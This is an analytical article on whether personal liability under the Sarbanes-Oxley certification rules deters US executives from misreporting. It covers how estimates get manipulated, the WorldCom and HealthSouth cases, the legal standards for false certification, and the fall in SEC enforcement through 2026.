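# Personal Legal Liability as a Deterrent to Executive Misreporting

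## Misreporting and the case for making executives personally liable

People who buy shares in a public company cannot inspect its books, so they rely on the reports its managers publish. Misreporting means publishing financial figures or statements that the people responsible know, or should know, are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to an investor. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and the finance chief of every public company to certify its periodic reports in their own names, and an officer who knowingly makes a false certification can go to prison. Judging this regime, or one like it, requires asking whether the threat will change what each officer reports. That depends partly on how much of the report the officer controls.

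### How a company produces its reports

A US public company normally files four periodic reports a year: a quarterly report (Form 10-Q) after each of the first three quarters and an annual report (Form 10-K) that includes the fourth. Larger companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file the quarterly report, and the rest have 45. An outside accounting firm audits the annual accounts but only reviews the quarterly ones, a lighter check that gives no opinion on whether the accounts are fair. This timetable dates from 1970 and may loosen. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a rule proposed in May by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would let companies replace the three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. The SEC is the federal regulator, which brings civil cases but cannot imprison anyone. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's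 *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented the view of a group of Wharton professors that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

Business units record sales and costs, and accounting staff at headquarters combine them. The staff then add estimates of figures that invoices don't show, such as the bills the company expects but has not received, or the share of customers who will never pay. The finance chief and the controller, who runs the accounting department, make the final decisions on these estimates. The two top officers certify the result, and the company files it. The SEC sets the topics that a report must cover, but it does not vouch for the accuracy of any report, as its investor education office explains in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*. SEC staff must review each company's financial statements at least once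 every three years.

An executive can distort the figures at several points in the reporting process. Estimates are the easiest to distort because a range of answers is defensible. An executive can also change the date on which a sale counts as revenue, or treat a payment as an asset, which spreads the cost over later years, rather than as an expense, which reduces profit now. Headquarters staff can also enter adjustments after the quarter has closed, once it is clear how far the company fell short. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, states that management is responsible for the controls that should prevent all this, but is also in a unique position to override them. Auditors give only partial protection, because they rarely authenticate documents and because several employees who agree on a false explanation can mislead an auditor who has done the job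 properly.

The telecoms company WorldCom used most of these methods. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), an inquiry for the company's board, found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries between 1999 and early 2002. Most of them hid "line costs", the cost of carrying calls and data. In 1999 and 2000 the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, and his senior accountants released accruals (sums set aside for expected bills) worth about $3.3 billion, which lowered reported costs by the same amount. By the end of 2000 they had nearly run out of accruals, and Sullivan then had $3.5 billion of ordinary running costs booked as assets. In the second quarter of 2001, booking $560 million this way turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a profit of $159 million.

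Accounting staff made the entries for Sullivan, sometimes for hundreds of millions of dollars, based only on a spoken instruction or an email. Many knew or suspected that the entries were wrong, but Beresford and colleagues concluded that few would risk their jobs by objecting forcefully. The two people at the top may never touch the ledger, so threatening them with liability can deter misreporting only if it changes the orders they give and the questions they ask.

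### Two ways to find $2 million

Suppose a company is about to report a profit of $98 million when investors expect $100 million. Its customers owe it $200 million, and experience suggests they will never pay 5% of this, so honest accounts would include a $10 million cost for bad debts. The finance chief changes the estimate to 4%, which cuts the cost to $8 million and raises profit to $100 million, although the business itself hasn't changed. Changing reported profit through accounting estimates and timing is called accrual manipulation. If 5% does go unpaid, the company will have to record the missing $2 million as a cost in a later period, when it will have another target to meet.

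Suppose instead that the finance chief leaves the estimate alone and cancels a $2 million research project planned for the last month of the year. Accounting rules charge most research spending against profit immediately, so profit is again $100 million. Changing reported profit by changing the business itself is called real earnings management. The company may have given up a project worth $5 million, but every figure in its report is true.

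The law treats the two very differently. An officer who certifies the second set of accounts is telling the truth, whereas one who certifies the first is lying if he did not believe the 4%. Even a small misstatement can be material if it hides a missed target. The line is often unclear in the accrual case, however. According to the audit standard, fraud need not begin as a grand plan, and managers may persuade themselves that a misstatement is just an aggressive reading of complex rules, or that it is temporary and better results will later correct it.

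Real earnings management is common. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, most of them in late 2003. They found that 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings, and that managers generally preferred making harmful business decisions to making accounting choices that the rules allowed. Executives had little reason to confess to accounting fraud in a survey, so the answers are a poor guide to how common fraud was. But they show that officers who give up accrual manipulation have another way to hit their targets. If the threat of personal liability drove officers to use it, reports would be more accurate, but shareholders might be worse off.

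### Why a fine on the company misses the decision-maker

The traditional penalty for a false report falls on the company, so its shareholders bear it. A finance chief who owns 0.1% of the shares might earn a $1 million bonus by reporting a false profit. If the SEC later fines the company $50 million, his shares lose about $50,000 in value. He keeps the bonus, and anything he made by selling shares while the price was too high, unless somebody takes the money back. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) argue more generally in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that managers who own little of the stock may break the law even when doing so costs the company more than it gains.

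The victims can also end up paying the company's fine. An investor who bought at the inflated price and still holds the shares loses once when the truth comes out and again when the company pays. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, has used this reasoning to oppose large corporate penalties. Better Markets (2025), an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, replied that it should lead him to pursue individuals. He has said he will. In remarks reported in Jenner & Block's *Announcement of Enforcement Results and Appointment of New Enforcement Director*, Atkins argued that holding wrongdoers accountable provides "stronger deterrence", which is a prediction about executives' behaviour that needs testing.

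One argument for fining the company is that it gives directors a reason to supervise the officers, whom they can dismiss or penalise through their pay more quickly than any court can. But this works only if the directors find out about the misreporting. WorldCom's board does not appear to have known of the fraud, and it relied so heavily on Sullivan and the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, that it had little chance of learning about it. The board had also lent Ebbers hundreds of millions of dollars so that he could meet his lenders' demands without selling his WorldCom shares, and the loans gave him another reason to want a high share price.

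### Enron, WorldCom and the plea of ignorance

Well before 2002, the SEC could sue executives personally for securities fraud, and the Department of Justice (DOJ) could prosecute them. Both had to prove scienter, a guilty state of mind, and the chief executive of a large company could say that other people had prepared the accounts. Enron, an energy trader that used complex partnerships to keep more than $500 million of debt off its books, went bankrupt in December 2001. Two months later, its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told a congressional hearing that he had been unaware of any arrangements meant to hide debts or inflate profits.

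WorldCom announced the first $3.8 billion of its false accounting in June 2002, but the evidence against its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, was uneven. Beresford and colleagues found clear evidence that Ebbers knew of practices that inflated revenue, including a voicemail in which Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, described some of the figures as "accounting fluff". On the larger matter of costs booked as assets, they had no direct evidence that Ebbers knew, only reports that Sullivan had said so, and they had not been able to interview either man. A jury convicted Ebbers in 2005 under older fraud laws, which showed that a plea of ignorance could fail, but the prosecution had needed an insider, Sullivan, to testify against him.

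In late June 2002 the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies, each with annual revenue of at least $1.2 billion, to certify their latest reports under oath, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Financial Reporting* (2002). On 30 July President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made certification a permanent duty at all public companies. *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005) compares the act with a law Congress passed in 1977, after scandals in which companies had falsified their books to hide bribes. While the 1977 law required companies to keep accurate records, the 2002 law put the duty on the chief executive personally, so it applied to officers who turned a "blind eye" as well as those who gave the orders. An officer who has signed a statement about the accounts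 will find it harder to deny responsibility for them.

### When a threat deters

The standard way to think about such a threat comes from the economics of crime, and in particular from work that Gary Becker published in 1968. Imagine an officer who cares only about himself and weighs a false report as he would any other gamble. He misreports when

**G > p × L**

Here G is what the executive gains from the false report, including his bonus, the higher share price and the job he keeps. The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone discovers the misreporting within a stated period, such as the years before he retires. L is what he loses if caught, including a monetary value for prison and disgrace, minus anything an insurer or the company pays for him. Many officers whose companies are caught never face a charge, so L has to be an average that includes officers who lose nothing. The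 product p × L is the expected sanction.

If the officer would gain $4 million by misreporting and lose $20 million if caught, a 10% chance of detection makes the expected sanction $2 million, so he misreports. The threat deters him only when the chance of detection exceeds 20%. For comparison, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about one corporate fraud in three comes to light in normal times, based on frauds that large US companies had begun before December 2001.

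Real officers are less calculating than this. Many would never sign a false report, whatever the gain, and others sign one without weighing the risks because they have persuaded themselves that the figures are nearly right. The formula also fits a first false entry better than later ones. Once the accounts are false, an honest report would expose the earlier misstatements and bring the officer a large and nearly certain loss. At WorldCom, Sullivan's remarks suggested that he planned to hide the inflated assets in a large restructuring charge later in 2002. A harsher penalty may give someone in that position another reason to continue misreporting.

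The formula treats certainty and severity of punishment as interchangeable. Certainty is the chance that misreporting ends in punishment, which requires both detection and a successful case. Severity is how much the punishment hurts. A 10% chance of losing $50 million and a 50% chance of losing $10 million both carry an expected sanction of $5 million, but in practice they probably don't deter equally. No prison term is long enough to deter an officer who is sure that nobody will find out. Heavier penalties can also make prosecutors and juries more reluctant, which lowers the certainty. Criminologists who study ordinary crime have mostly found that certainty deters more reliably than severity, though executives have more to lose than most offenders and may respond differently. Long maximum sentences are weak evidence of deterrence without data on how often officers receive them.

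Liability can also do more than deter. An order that bars a person from serving as an officer or director of any public company mainly incapacitates, by removing the offender from such roles, and it can protect investors even if it deters nobody else. However, if the pressure that produced the false figures remains, the successor may give in to it too. Damages compensate investors, and can do so fully when an insurer pays, although the officer then feels very little. Prison both incapacitates and deters. A regime might therefore compensate victims and remove offenders without changing what the next finance chief reports.

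So whether the threat changes what an officer reports comes down to a series of narrower questions, roughly in this order:

1. What do the two officers sign, and when is a false signature a crime?
2. How often do the SEC and the DOJ charge officers?
3. Who pays when investors sue or a company tries to recover an officer's bonus?
4. With realistic figures in the formula, does misreporting still pay?
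5. Did financial reports change once officers had to certify them?
6. Do enforcement and private lawsuits deter other companies' officers?
7. Did misconduct move to places that the threat does not reach, such as real earnings management?
8. What remains of the threat when an AI system, which has no salary or liberty to lose, prepares the report or decides what goes into it?
9. Which people could answer for that system's work?

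## What the officers sign and when a false signature is a crime

The chief executive and the finance chief of a US public company each sign two certificates with every quarterly and annual report. The two overlap so much that an officer who lies in one has almost always lied in the other. A false certificate under Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can lead to a civil case, in which the officer can lose money and the right to run a public company. Section 906 is part of the federal criminal code, so an officer who lies in that certificate can go to prison.

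### The civil certificate

Section 302 listed what the officers must state, and the SEC turned the list into Rule 13a-14. The agency announced the rule in the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), which prescribes the exact wording and forbids officers to change it in any respect, so nobody can add a hedge of his own. In the 2002 version, each officer certifies that:

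1. he or she has reviewed the report;
2. based on his or her knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading;
3. based on his or her knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information fairly present, in all material respects, the company's condition, results and cash flows;
4. the two officers are responsible for "disclosure controls", the procedures that bring important information to them in time, and have designed them, evaluated them and published their conclusions;
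5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in internal controls, and about any fraud, material or not, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls;
6. the report discloses any significant changes in those controls since the evaluation.

The SEC revised this wording in 2003 to refer to internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep the accounting records accurate and spending authorised (Federal Register, 2003).

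Officers already routinely confirmed to their auditors that the accounts were fair under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US accounting rules. The SEC deliberately left GAAP out of the certificate's promise of fair presentation. In the SEC's view, fair presentation also requires suitable accounting policies and any extra disclosure investors need for an accurate and complete picture. An officer can therefore follow every accounting rule and still sign a false certificate. Section 906 uses the same phrase, and two defence lawyers, Salky and Rosman (2004), pointed out in *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?* that such an officer could in theory commit a crime.

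The statements about controls are meant to stop a chief executive from blaming the people who prepared the accounts, an excuse that the words "based on my knowledge" seem to allow. An officer who says nobody told him about a misstatement has also certified that he built and tested a system for telling him. He may still be honest, but he now has to explain why the system failed. For the annual reports of foreign companies, the SEC estimated that reading the report and thinking critically about it before signing would add only five hours of work.

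A false certificate exposes the officer to an SEC case and, if it amounts to fraud, to suits by investors. It can also help show that he is unfit for office, and a court may then bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company.

### The criminal certificate

The Section 906 certificate is much shorter. The officer states that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and that it fairly presents the company's financial condition and results in all material respects. The certificate has no qualifier about knowledge, but the penalties apply only to an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer does so "willfully".

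Some of these rules predated the act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities* (2002), officers already had to sign their companies' reports, and a majority of the directors had to sign the annual one. None of them had to vouch for the contents, but knowingly filing a false report was already a crime, and the act raised the penalties for that offence too.

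| Offence by an individual | Maximum before the act | Maximum after it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly and wilfully filing a false report | 10 years, $1 million | 20 years, $5 million |
| Mail or wire fraud (most cases) | 5 years in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Scheme to defraud a public company's investors | No specific offence | 25 years in prison |
| Knowingly certifying a false report | No such offence | 10 years, $1 million |
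| Wilfully certifying a false report | No such offence | 20 years, $5 million |

Without Section 906, a chief executive who wilfully filed false accounts would still face 20 years for the filing and 25 for the scheme. The section added a personal statement, similar to a sworn one, by two named people, which removes any argument about who vouched for the figures. It also added a lesser offence for an officer who knew the report was false, even if prosecutors cannot show he knew he was breaking the law. That officer now faces 10 years, a penalty that previously applied only to wilful offenders.

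The SEC's June 2002 order to 947 large companies, the forerunner of these certificates, also covered proxy materials, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, and reports on Form 8-K, which they file when something important happens between periodic reports. The permanent certificates cover neither. Companies usually publish their quarterly profit first in an earnings release attached to a Form 8-K, so the figure that moves the share price often reaches investors before anyone has certified it.

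### Four signings a year, or two

The SEC's proposal on half-yearly reporting (comment file S7-2026-15) would widen that gap for companies that choose it. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains that the certificates would stay the same, but officers of companies that opted in would sign them twice a year instead of four times and would disclose changes in internal control less often. The SEC has asked for comments on both effects.

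Such a company could still announce its first-quarter and third-quarter profits in earnings releases. If its finance chief overstated profit by $2 million in the March quarter and reversed the entry in June, the March release would be false, but the half-year accounts and the certificates would be correct. The general law of fraud would still apply to the release, as it does now, but the two officers would no longer have to sign the figures, or refuse to, soon after the quarter ended. The SEC has asked whether these companies should have to "file" their releases instead of furnishing them, which would increase the companies' legal exposure, and whether auditors should review the releases. Comments closed on 6 July, and the proposal has no effective date.

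### One false quarter, two certificates

Suppose the finance chief who added $2 million to profit by cutting his bad-debt estimate from 5% to 4% did so in a quarterly report. He did not believe the 4% estimate, and he is now about to sign.

On the civil certificate, he can truthfully state that he has reviewed the report. His statements that it is accurate and fairly presents the company's results are false if the $2 million is material. He will argue that 2% of profit is trivial, and the SEC will answer that it hid a missed target. He cannot make that argument about the statement on fraud, which covers any fraud by management, "whether or not material". To make that statement truthfully, he would have to report himself to the auditors. His conclusion that the controls work is also hard to defend, because he has just overridden one.

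Whether the criminal certificate is false also depends on fair presentation. If the $2 million is material and he knew the estimate was false, he has committed the 10-year offence. If he also knew that the law forbade him to certify it, he has committed the 20-year one. A prosecutor would find it hardest to prove what he believed, because 4% might have been a defensible estimate if somebody had reached it honestly. As evidence of his belief, an email telling the controller to "find two million" would matter far more at trial than the signature.

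Salky and Rosman observed that an officer who knows a report is false can lawfully delay filing it until he has corrected it, and that the statutory penalty for lateness was only $100 a day, which the company pays. The delay would probably hurt the company much more by lowering its share price.

### What the chief executive must have known

The chief executive signs the same two certificates. If she did not choose the 4%, her liability depends on how much she knew. If she asked about the estimate and the finance chief gave her a convincing false explanation, she has a good defence to any claim about her own certificate. The company has still broken the law, because its duty to file accurate reports does not depend on anyone's intentions.

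She was negligent if a careful chief executive would have asked why the estimate had moved and she signed without asking. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Aaron v. SEC*, the SEC can bring some civil charges for negligence alone, mainly over the sale of securities. Negligence is not enough for a securities fraud charge under the main antifraud rule or for a charge under Section 906.

Recklessness is more serious. Suppose the controller had emailed her that customers were paying late and that nothing supported the lower figure, and she signed anyway. Most courts would count this as scienter, so the SEC or investors could sue her for fraud. Investors have tried to use the certificate itself as proof of scienter, but Zito's *SOX 302 Certifications*, a 2007 review of the cases, found that courts almost uniformly refused to accept it. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), a federal appeals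 court held that a certificate is evidence of scienter only if the officer had reason to suspect the accounts, because of glaring irregularities or other "red flags". Otherwise, the court reasoned, every accounting error at a public company would support a claim of fraud. A trial court in Washington state accepted that the act made it somewhat easier to infer recklessness in an officer who had deliberately ignored problems. It still dismissed the case because the investors had not pleaded the required specific facts about what the officer knew or ignored.

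For years it was also unclear whether a false certificate violated Rule 13a-14. In *SEC v. Jensen*, a case against the former chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a water-treatment company, the trial judge read the rule as requiring only a signature, so even a false certificate could satisfy it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in 2016. It held that the SEC can sue under the rule when an officer certifies a false or misleading report, as well as when he fails to certify one. The decision allowed the SEC to charge officers for the false certification itself, separately from fraud.

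How much the officer must have known under that charge is open to argument. Zito thought that Section 302 implied strict liability, meaning liability without fault. That is hard to reconcile with the two statements about accuracy, which the officer makes only to the best of her knowledge. An honest officer's statements can therefore be true even if the accounts are wrong. The statements about controls give the SEC a better argument against an officer who knew little because she never looked.

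To convict the chief executive, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she knew the report was materially wrong. Recklessness is not enough, so the controller's unread email does not suffice. But under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, or wilful blindness, a jury can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court described the doctrine's two elements in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed it from criminal law. The defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Both elements are probably present if the chief executive suspected the estimate was false and told the controller to keep the bad-debt file away from her, but neither is present if she was merely too busy to read the file.

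Conscious avoidance, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, matters most for executives who give orders but don't make the accounting entries themselves. The judge at Bernard Ebbers's WorldCom trial instructed the jury on it, and an appeals court upheld the instruction in 2006. But the doctrine can establish only that an officer knew the facts. For the offence punishable by up to 20 years in prison, prosecutors must still prove that the officer meant to break the law.

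### Asking subordinates to sign

Many companies use sub-certification to try to narrow the gap between what the two officers sign and what they know. Before each filing, controllers and division heads sign statements to the officers that the figures from their part of the business are right and that they know of no fraud. Zito notes that no law requires this and that lawyers, accountants and consultants devised it to protect the officers.

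Sub-certification can also inform the officers. A manager who would keep quiet about a doubtful entry may hesitate to sign a statement that there isn't one. At WorldCom, sub-certification would have forced the accounting staff who had doubts to lie in writing or refuse to sign. A refusal alerts an honest chief executive to a possible problem. It also puts a dishonest one at legal risk, because courts look for such red flags.

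Clean sub-certificates from subordinates make recklessness harder to prove, because the chief executive can argue that she asked everyone and that everyone assured her. Zito doubted that relying on subordinates would be enough to save an officer after a restatement, a formal correction of published accounts. Subordinates who sign sub-certificates do not take over the officers' duty under Rule 13a-14, which covers only the chief executive and the finance chief. Zito found no case in which the SEC had treated a false sub-certificate as a violation of Section 302. A subordinate who helped falsify the accounts can face other charges, but his signature adds little to them.

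Signed paperwork can do little to prevent misreporting when senior executives are involved in it, as the case of the hospital company Tenet Healthcare shows. In a case filed in 2007, the SEC alleged that Tenet's executives had met earnings targets by exploiting a loophole in Medicare's extra payments for very sick patients, without telling investors. Gross revenues had risen by 118% while costs rose by 16.5%. When an analyst worked out the reason, the shares lost about half their value, or $11.3 billion. Tenet paid a $10 million penalty without admitting the allegations. The executives the SEC charged had all signed sub-certificates and were mainly responsible for the company's financial reporting.

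The $2 million example has the same weakness. The controller would normally address his sub-certificate on bad debts to the finance chief, who already knows the estimate is false. The chief executive would get the warning only if the sub-certificate reached her unedited.

### HealthSouth

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud that inflated profits between 1996 and 2002 to meet Wall Street's expectations. PBS NewsHour's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* put the fraud at $2.7 billion. Two executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty in March 2003 to offences that included false certification. In all, 15 former executives pleaded guilty, including five former finance chiefs.

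A grand jury indicted Scrushy in October 2003 on 85 counts. Only three concerned certificates, because most of the fraud took place before the act was passed and the act could not apply to earlier conduct. Prosecutors alleged that Scrushy had wilfully certified a false report for the second quarter of 2002. They also alleged that he had caused the officers then in post to certify the third-quarter report, and had tried to get the finance chief to certify an amended version of it. Prosecutors were therefore willing to use Section 906 against an executive for getting others to certify a report, or trying to, as well as for certifying one himself.

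Scrushy asked the judge to dismiss these counts, arguing that the section was unconstitutionally vague. He said that anyone who certifies a report they know to be false does so wilfully, so nobody could tell the 10-year offence from the 20-year one. He also objected that "fairly presents" and "in all material respects" were matters of opinion. Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected both arguments in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy* in November 2004. She wrote that accountants had worked with the disputed phrases for years, and that tax law had long punished people who wilfully sign returns they do not believe to be true.

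To defend the section, however, the government had to explain what "willfully" added, and the judge held it to that explanation. For the 20-year offence, the only one it had charged, the government would have to prove that Scrushy knew the report was materially false and certified it anyway, that he knew the law forbade this, and that he specifically intended to break the law. The judge upheld the section, but the prosecutors went to trial with a heavy burden of proof.

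Prosecutors believed they could meet the burden of proof. All five former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy, and Owens had secretly recorded conversations for the FBI in March 2003. The defence accepted there had been a fraud but blamed it on "rats in the accounting department". It argued that the witnesses had hidden the scheme from the company's lawyers and auditors, so they could have hidden it from Scrushy too, and that they were now lying for their own benefit. In June 2005, after a four-month trial and three weeks of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

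Only one of those counts was for false certification, and it depended largely on the basic fraud charge. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* quoted a securities lawyer, Timothy Hoeffner, who called it "just another variation" on that charge. If the jurors had decided that Scrushy knew of the fraud, a conviction for false certification would have followed almost automatically. They did not, and his signature alone was not enough to convict him. The jurors also had to work through a 37-page verdict form, in which the certification question was easy to overlook.

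Lawyers disagreed about how much Scrushy's acquittal showed. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, told the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* that jurors in a neutral city, some of them with business experience, would have convicted quickly. Scrushy was a well-known local philanthropist who had recently begun preaching in Birmingham's churches. A few months earlier, a New York jury had rejected the same claim of ignorance and convicted Ebbers, although only one finance chief had testified against him. Given that conviction, Scrushy's acquittal is weak evidence that the statute cannot work. It more strongly suggests that certification did not solve the problem that led Congress to require it, because prosecutors still needed insiders to prove what the chief executive knew, and those insiders were confessed criminals with reasons to please the government.

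Charna Sherman, a white-collar defence lawyer, thought the HealthSouth case could also make it harder for prosecutors to persuade junior executives to testify, which they do by threatening them with long sentences. The HealthSouth executives who took plea bargains were convicted, while the man they accused was acquitted, so the next finance chief in their position might prefer to go to trial.

In 2009 an Alabama judge found Scrushy responsible for the fraud in a civil lawsuit that shareholders had brought on HealthSouth's behalf, and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The shareholders had to prove only that he more likely than not knew about the fraud.

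## Checking how often officers are charged

An officer tempted to misreport would want to know how often the SEC or the DOJ charges people in his position. The SEC's headline figures don't show this, because most of its cases don't involve the accounts of public companies. Narrower counts suggest that charges over a false certificate are very rare and the SEC brought far fewer cases against public companies in 2026 than in earlier years.

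### From investigation to charge

A case can begin with a tip, a restatement or an unexplained fall in the share price. In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025, the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, according to its annual results, as reprinted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Enforcement staff follow up some of these by requesting documents and questioning witnesses, with subpoenas if necessary. Most investigations end without a charge. That year the SEC closed 1,095 matters and filed 303 standalone cases, which are new cases rather than follow-ups to earlier ones.

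SEC staff who want to charge an officer usually tell him so in a "Wells notice" and let him reply before the commissioners vote. Many officers then settle, normally without admitting or denying the allegations. A settlement may require the officer to return what he gained, pay a penalty and accept an officer-and-director bar. If he refuses to settle, the SEC has to sue him in federal court to obtain a penalty for fraud, because the Supreme Court decided in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants facing such penalties have a right to a jury.

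Companies often settle while their former executives contest the charges. Jones Day's *SEC Enforcement In Financial Reporting And Disclosure* (2026), a law firm's review of the year's cases, describes one example. In March 2025 a biopharmaceutical company agreed to pay $2.5 million for failing to disclose a regulator's criticism of its main cancer drug. Three of the company's former executives did not settle, so the SEC had to sue them. Executives may be defending their careers, while a company can pay and move on. The annual statistics therefore record the company's penalty promptly but may not show the outcome for its officers until years later.

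SEC staff can pass their evidence to the DOJ at any stage, but a referral is only a request for prosecutors to look at the case. Prosecutors decide for themselves whether to bring charges, and they need stronger proof than the SEC does. Many officers who settle with the SEC never face a criminal charge. If both agencies bring a case, the court often pauses the civil one until the criminal one is over.

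### Which cases to count

Besides the 303 standalone cases, the SEC's 456 actions in fiscal 2025 included 69 "follow-on" proceedings, which seek to suspend or bar people because of an earlier conviction or court order, and cases against companies that had failed to file reports. Standalone cases are the better measure, but most of them concern matters other than company reporting, such as Ponzi schemes, insider trading and investment advisers who mislead their clients. Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson (2026), in *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture Of SEC Enforcement Trajectory*, estimated that company reporting accounted for about 18% of actions in the first half of fiscal 2026 and about 10% in the third quarter.

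Figures on "individuals" can also include people who are not officers of reporting companies. In fiscal 2025, the SEC obtained orders barring 119 people from serving as officers or directors, but it can seek such a bar against the founder of a Ponzi scheme as well as the finance chief of a listed company. The useful number for judging the threat to certifying officers is how many officers of reporting companies the SEC or the DOJ charged over their companies' reports.

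Even with that number, an officer could not work out his chance of being charged if he misreported, because he would also need to know how many officers misreport, including those who are never caught. Cases could fall because fewer officers are lying or because the SEC is looking less hard, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

### Cases over false certificates

*Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025), the fullest study of certification cases, covers more than two decades of the SEC's use of Rule 13a-14, which requires the civil certificate. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Steinberg and Steinberg report that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions under the rule against chief executives and chief financial officers from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 1,367 actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 2024 alone.

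The certification figure works out to roughly one action a year for every 1,600 signing officers. About 4,000 companies are listed on the main US exchanges, and two officers sign at each, which makes about 8,000 officers. Two dozen actions in five years is about five a year. Counting officers charged instead of actions would raise the rate a little, because some actions name both officers, and including smaller companies whose shares trade outside the exchanges would lower it.

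The targets were also atypical in that most ran small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg describe enforcement against the chief executives and finance chiefs of S&P 500 companies, roughly the 500 largest, as "nearly nonexistent". Small companies may misreport more often because they tend to have weaker controls. But their officers also have less money for their defence and are more likely to have handled the entries themselves, which makes their state of mind easier to prove. Officers of the largest companies, whose false reports could cost investors the most, have therefore had the least to fear from this rule.

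The SEC almost never charges an officer under the certification rule alone. Steinberg and Steinberg found no standalone case for negligent certification and apparently only one for knowing misconduct. In nearly all the other cases, the SEC added the certification charge to a fraud case. The SEC has settled many certification claims on the basis of negligence, which gives both sides a milder charge to agree on, but if the officer refuses to settle, the SEC charges him with fraud as well.

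Jones Day describes a typical case. In January 2025 a pharmaceutical company and its former finance chief settled SEC charges that the company had earned much of its revenue from illegal veterinary prescriptions. The SEC charged him under Rule 13a-14, the antifraud rules, and rules on false records and misleading auditors. He accepted bars on serving as an officer or director and on practising before the SEC as an accountant. The other charges would probably have supported the same result even if he had never signed a certificate.

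Steinberg and Steinberg regard negligent certification as "low hanging fruit" that the SEC has chosen not to pursue. They assume the rule covers negligence, which is debatable, and the SEC may have avoided cases based on the certificate alone partly because it feared losing one. Whatever the reason, a chief executive who signs without asking enough questions has had almost no reason to fear such a case.

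These counts leave out the criminal certification under Section 906, which only the DOJ can enforce. The DOJ has won some convictions under that section, including the guilty pleas at HealthSouth. But these convictions are a poor measure of how often officers go to prison for false reports, because prosecutors can charge the same conduct as fraud, and a plea bargain may drop the certification charge. A fair count would include every officer convicted of any crime over a company's published figures.

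### The fall in cases since 2024

The SEC brought 583 actions in total in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Cases against public companies fell much faster. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025), which uses a database the consultancy runs with New York University, counted 80 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2024 and 56 in 2025. Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026) reports that the next edition counted 16 in 2026, the fewest since the database's records begin in fiscal 2010.

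| SEC actions by fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Standalone actions | 431 | 303 | 235 |
| Against public companies and subsidiaries | 80 | 56 | 16 |
| Of these, alleging faulty reporting or disclosure (approximate) | 25 | 22 | 8 |

The cases in the last row are the closest to misreporting. Their number fell by nearly two-thirds between 2025 and 2026, slightly less than the 71% fall in all public-company cases, so they made up a larger share of the 2026 total.

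The comparison between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 is really between two sets of SEC leaders. The SEC filed 52 of its 56 fiscal 2025 actions before its previous chair, Gary Gensler, left on 20 January 2025, and only three in the second half of that fiscal year. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026* counted five in the first half of fiscal 2026, which leaves 11 for the second half. The SEC was therefore bringing more of these cases by late fiscal 2026 than a year earlier, but still far fewer than under Gensler.

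Accounting cases show a similar drop. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*, which uses calendar years, found that the SEC began 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, 68% fewer than in 2024. Only four came in the eight months after Paul Atkins took over as chair in April. The previous two chairs had overseen 17 and 30 at the same point in their terms.

### Whether fewer officers faced charges

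The SEC could charge more officers while bringing fewer cases if it shifted its attention from companies to the people who run them, and its leaders say they have done so. According to *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* (Randall, 2026), about two-thirds of the SEC's standalone actions in fiscal 2026 charged at least one individual, and the agency presented this figure as central to deterrence.

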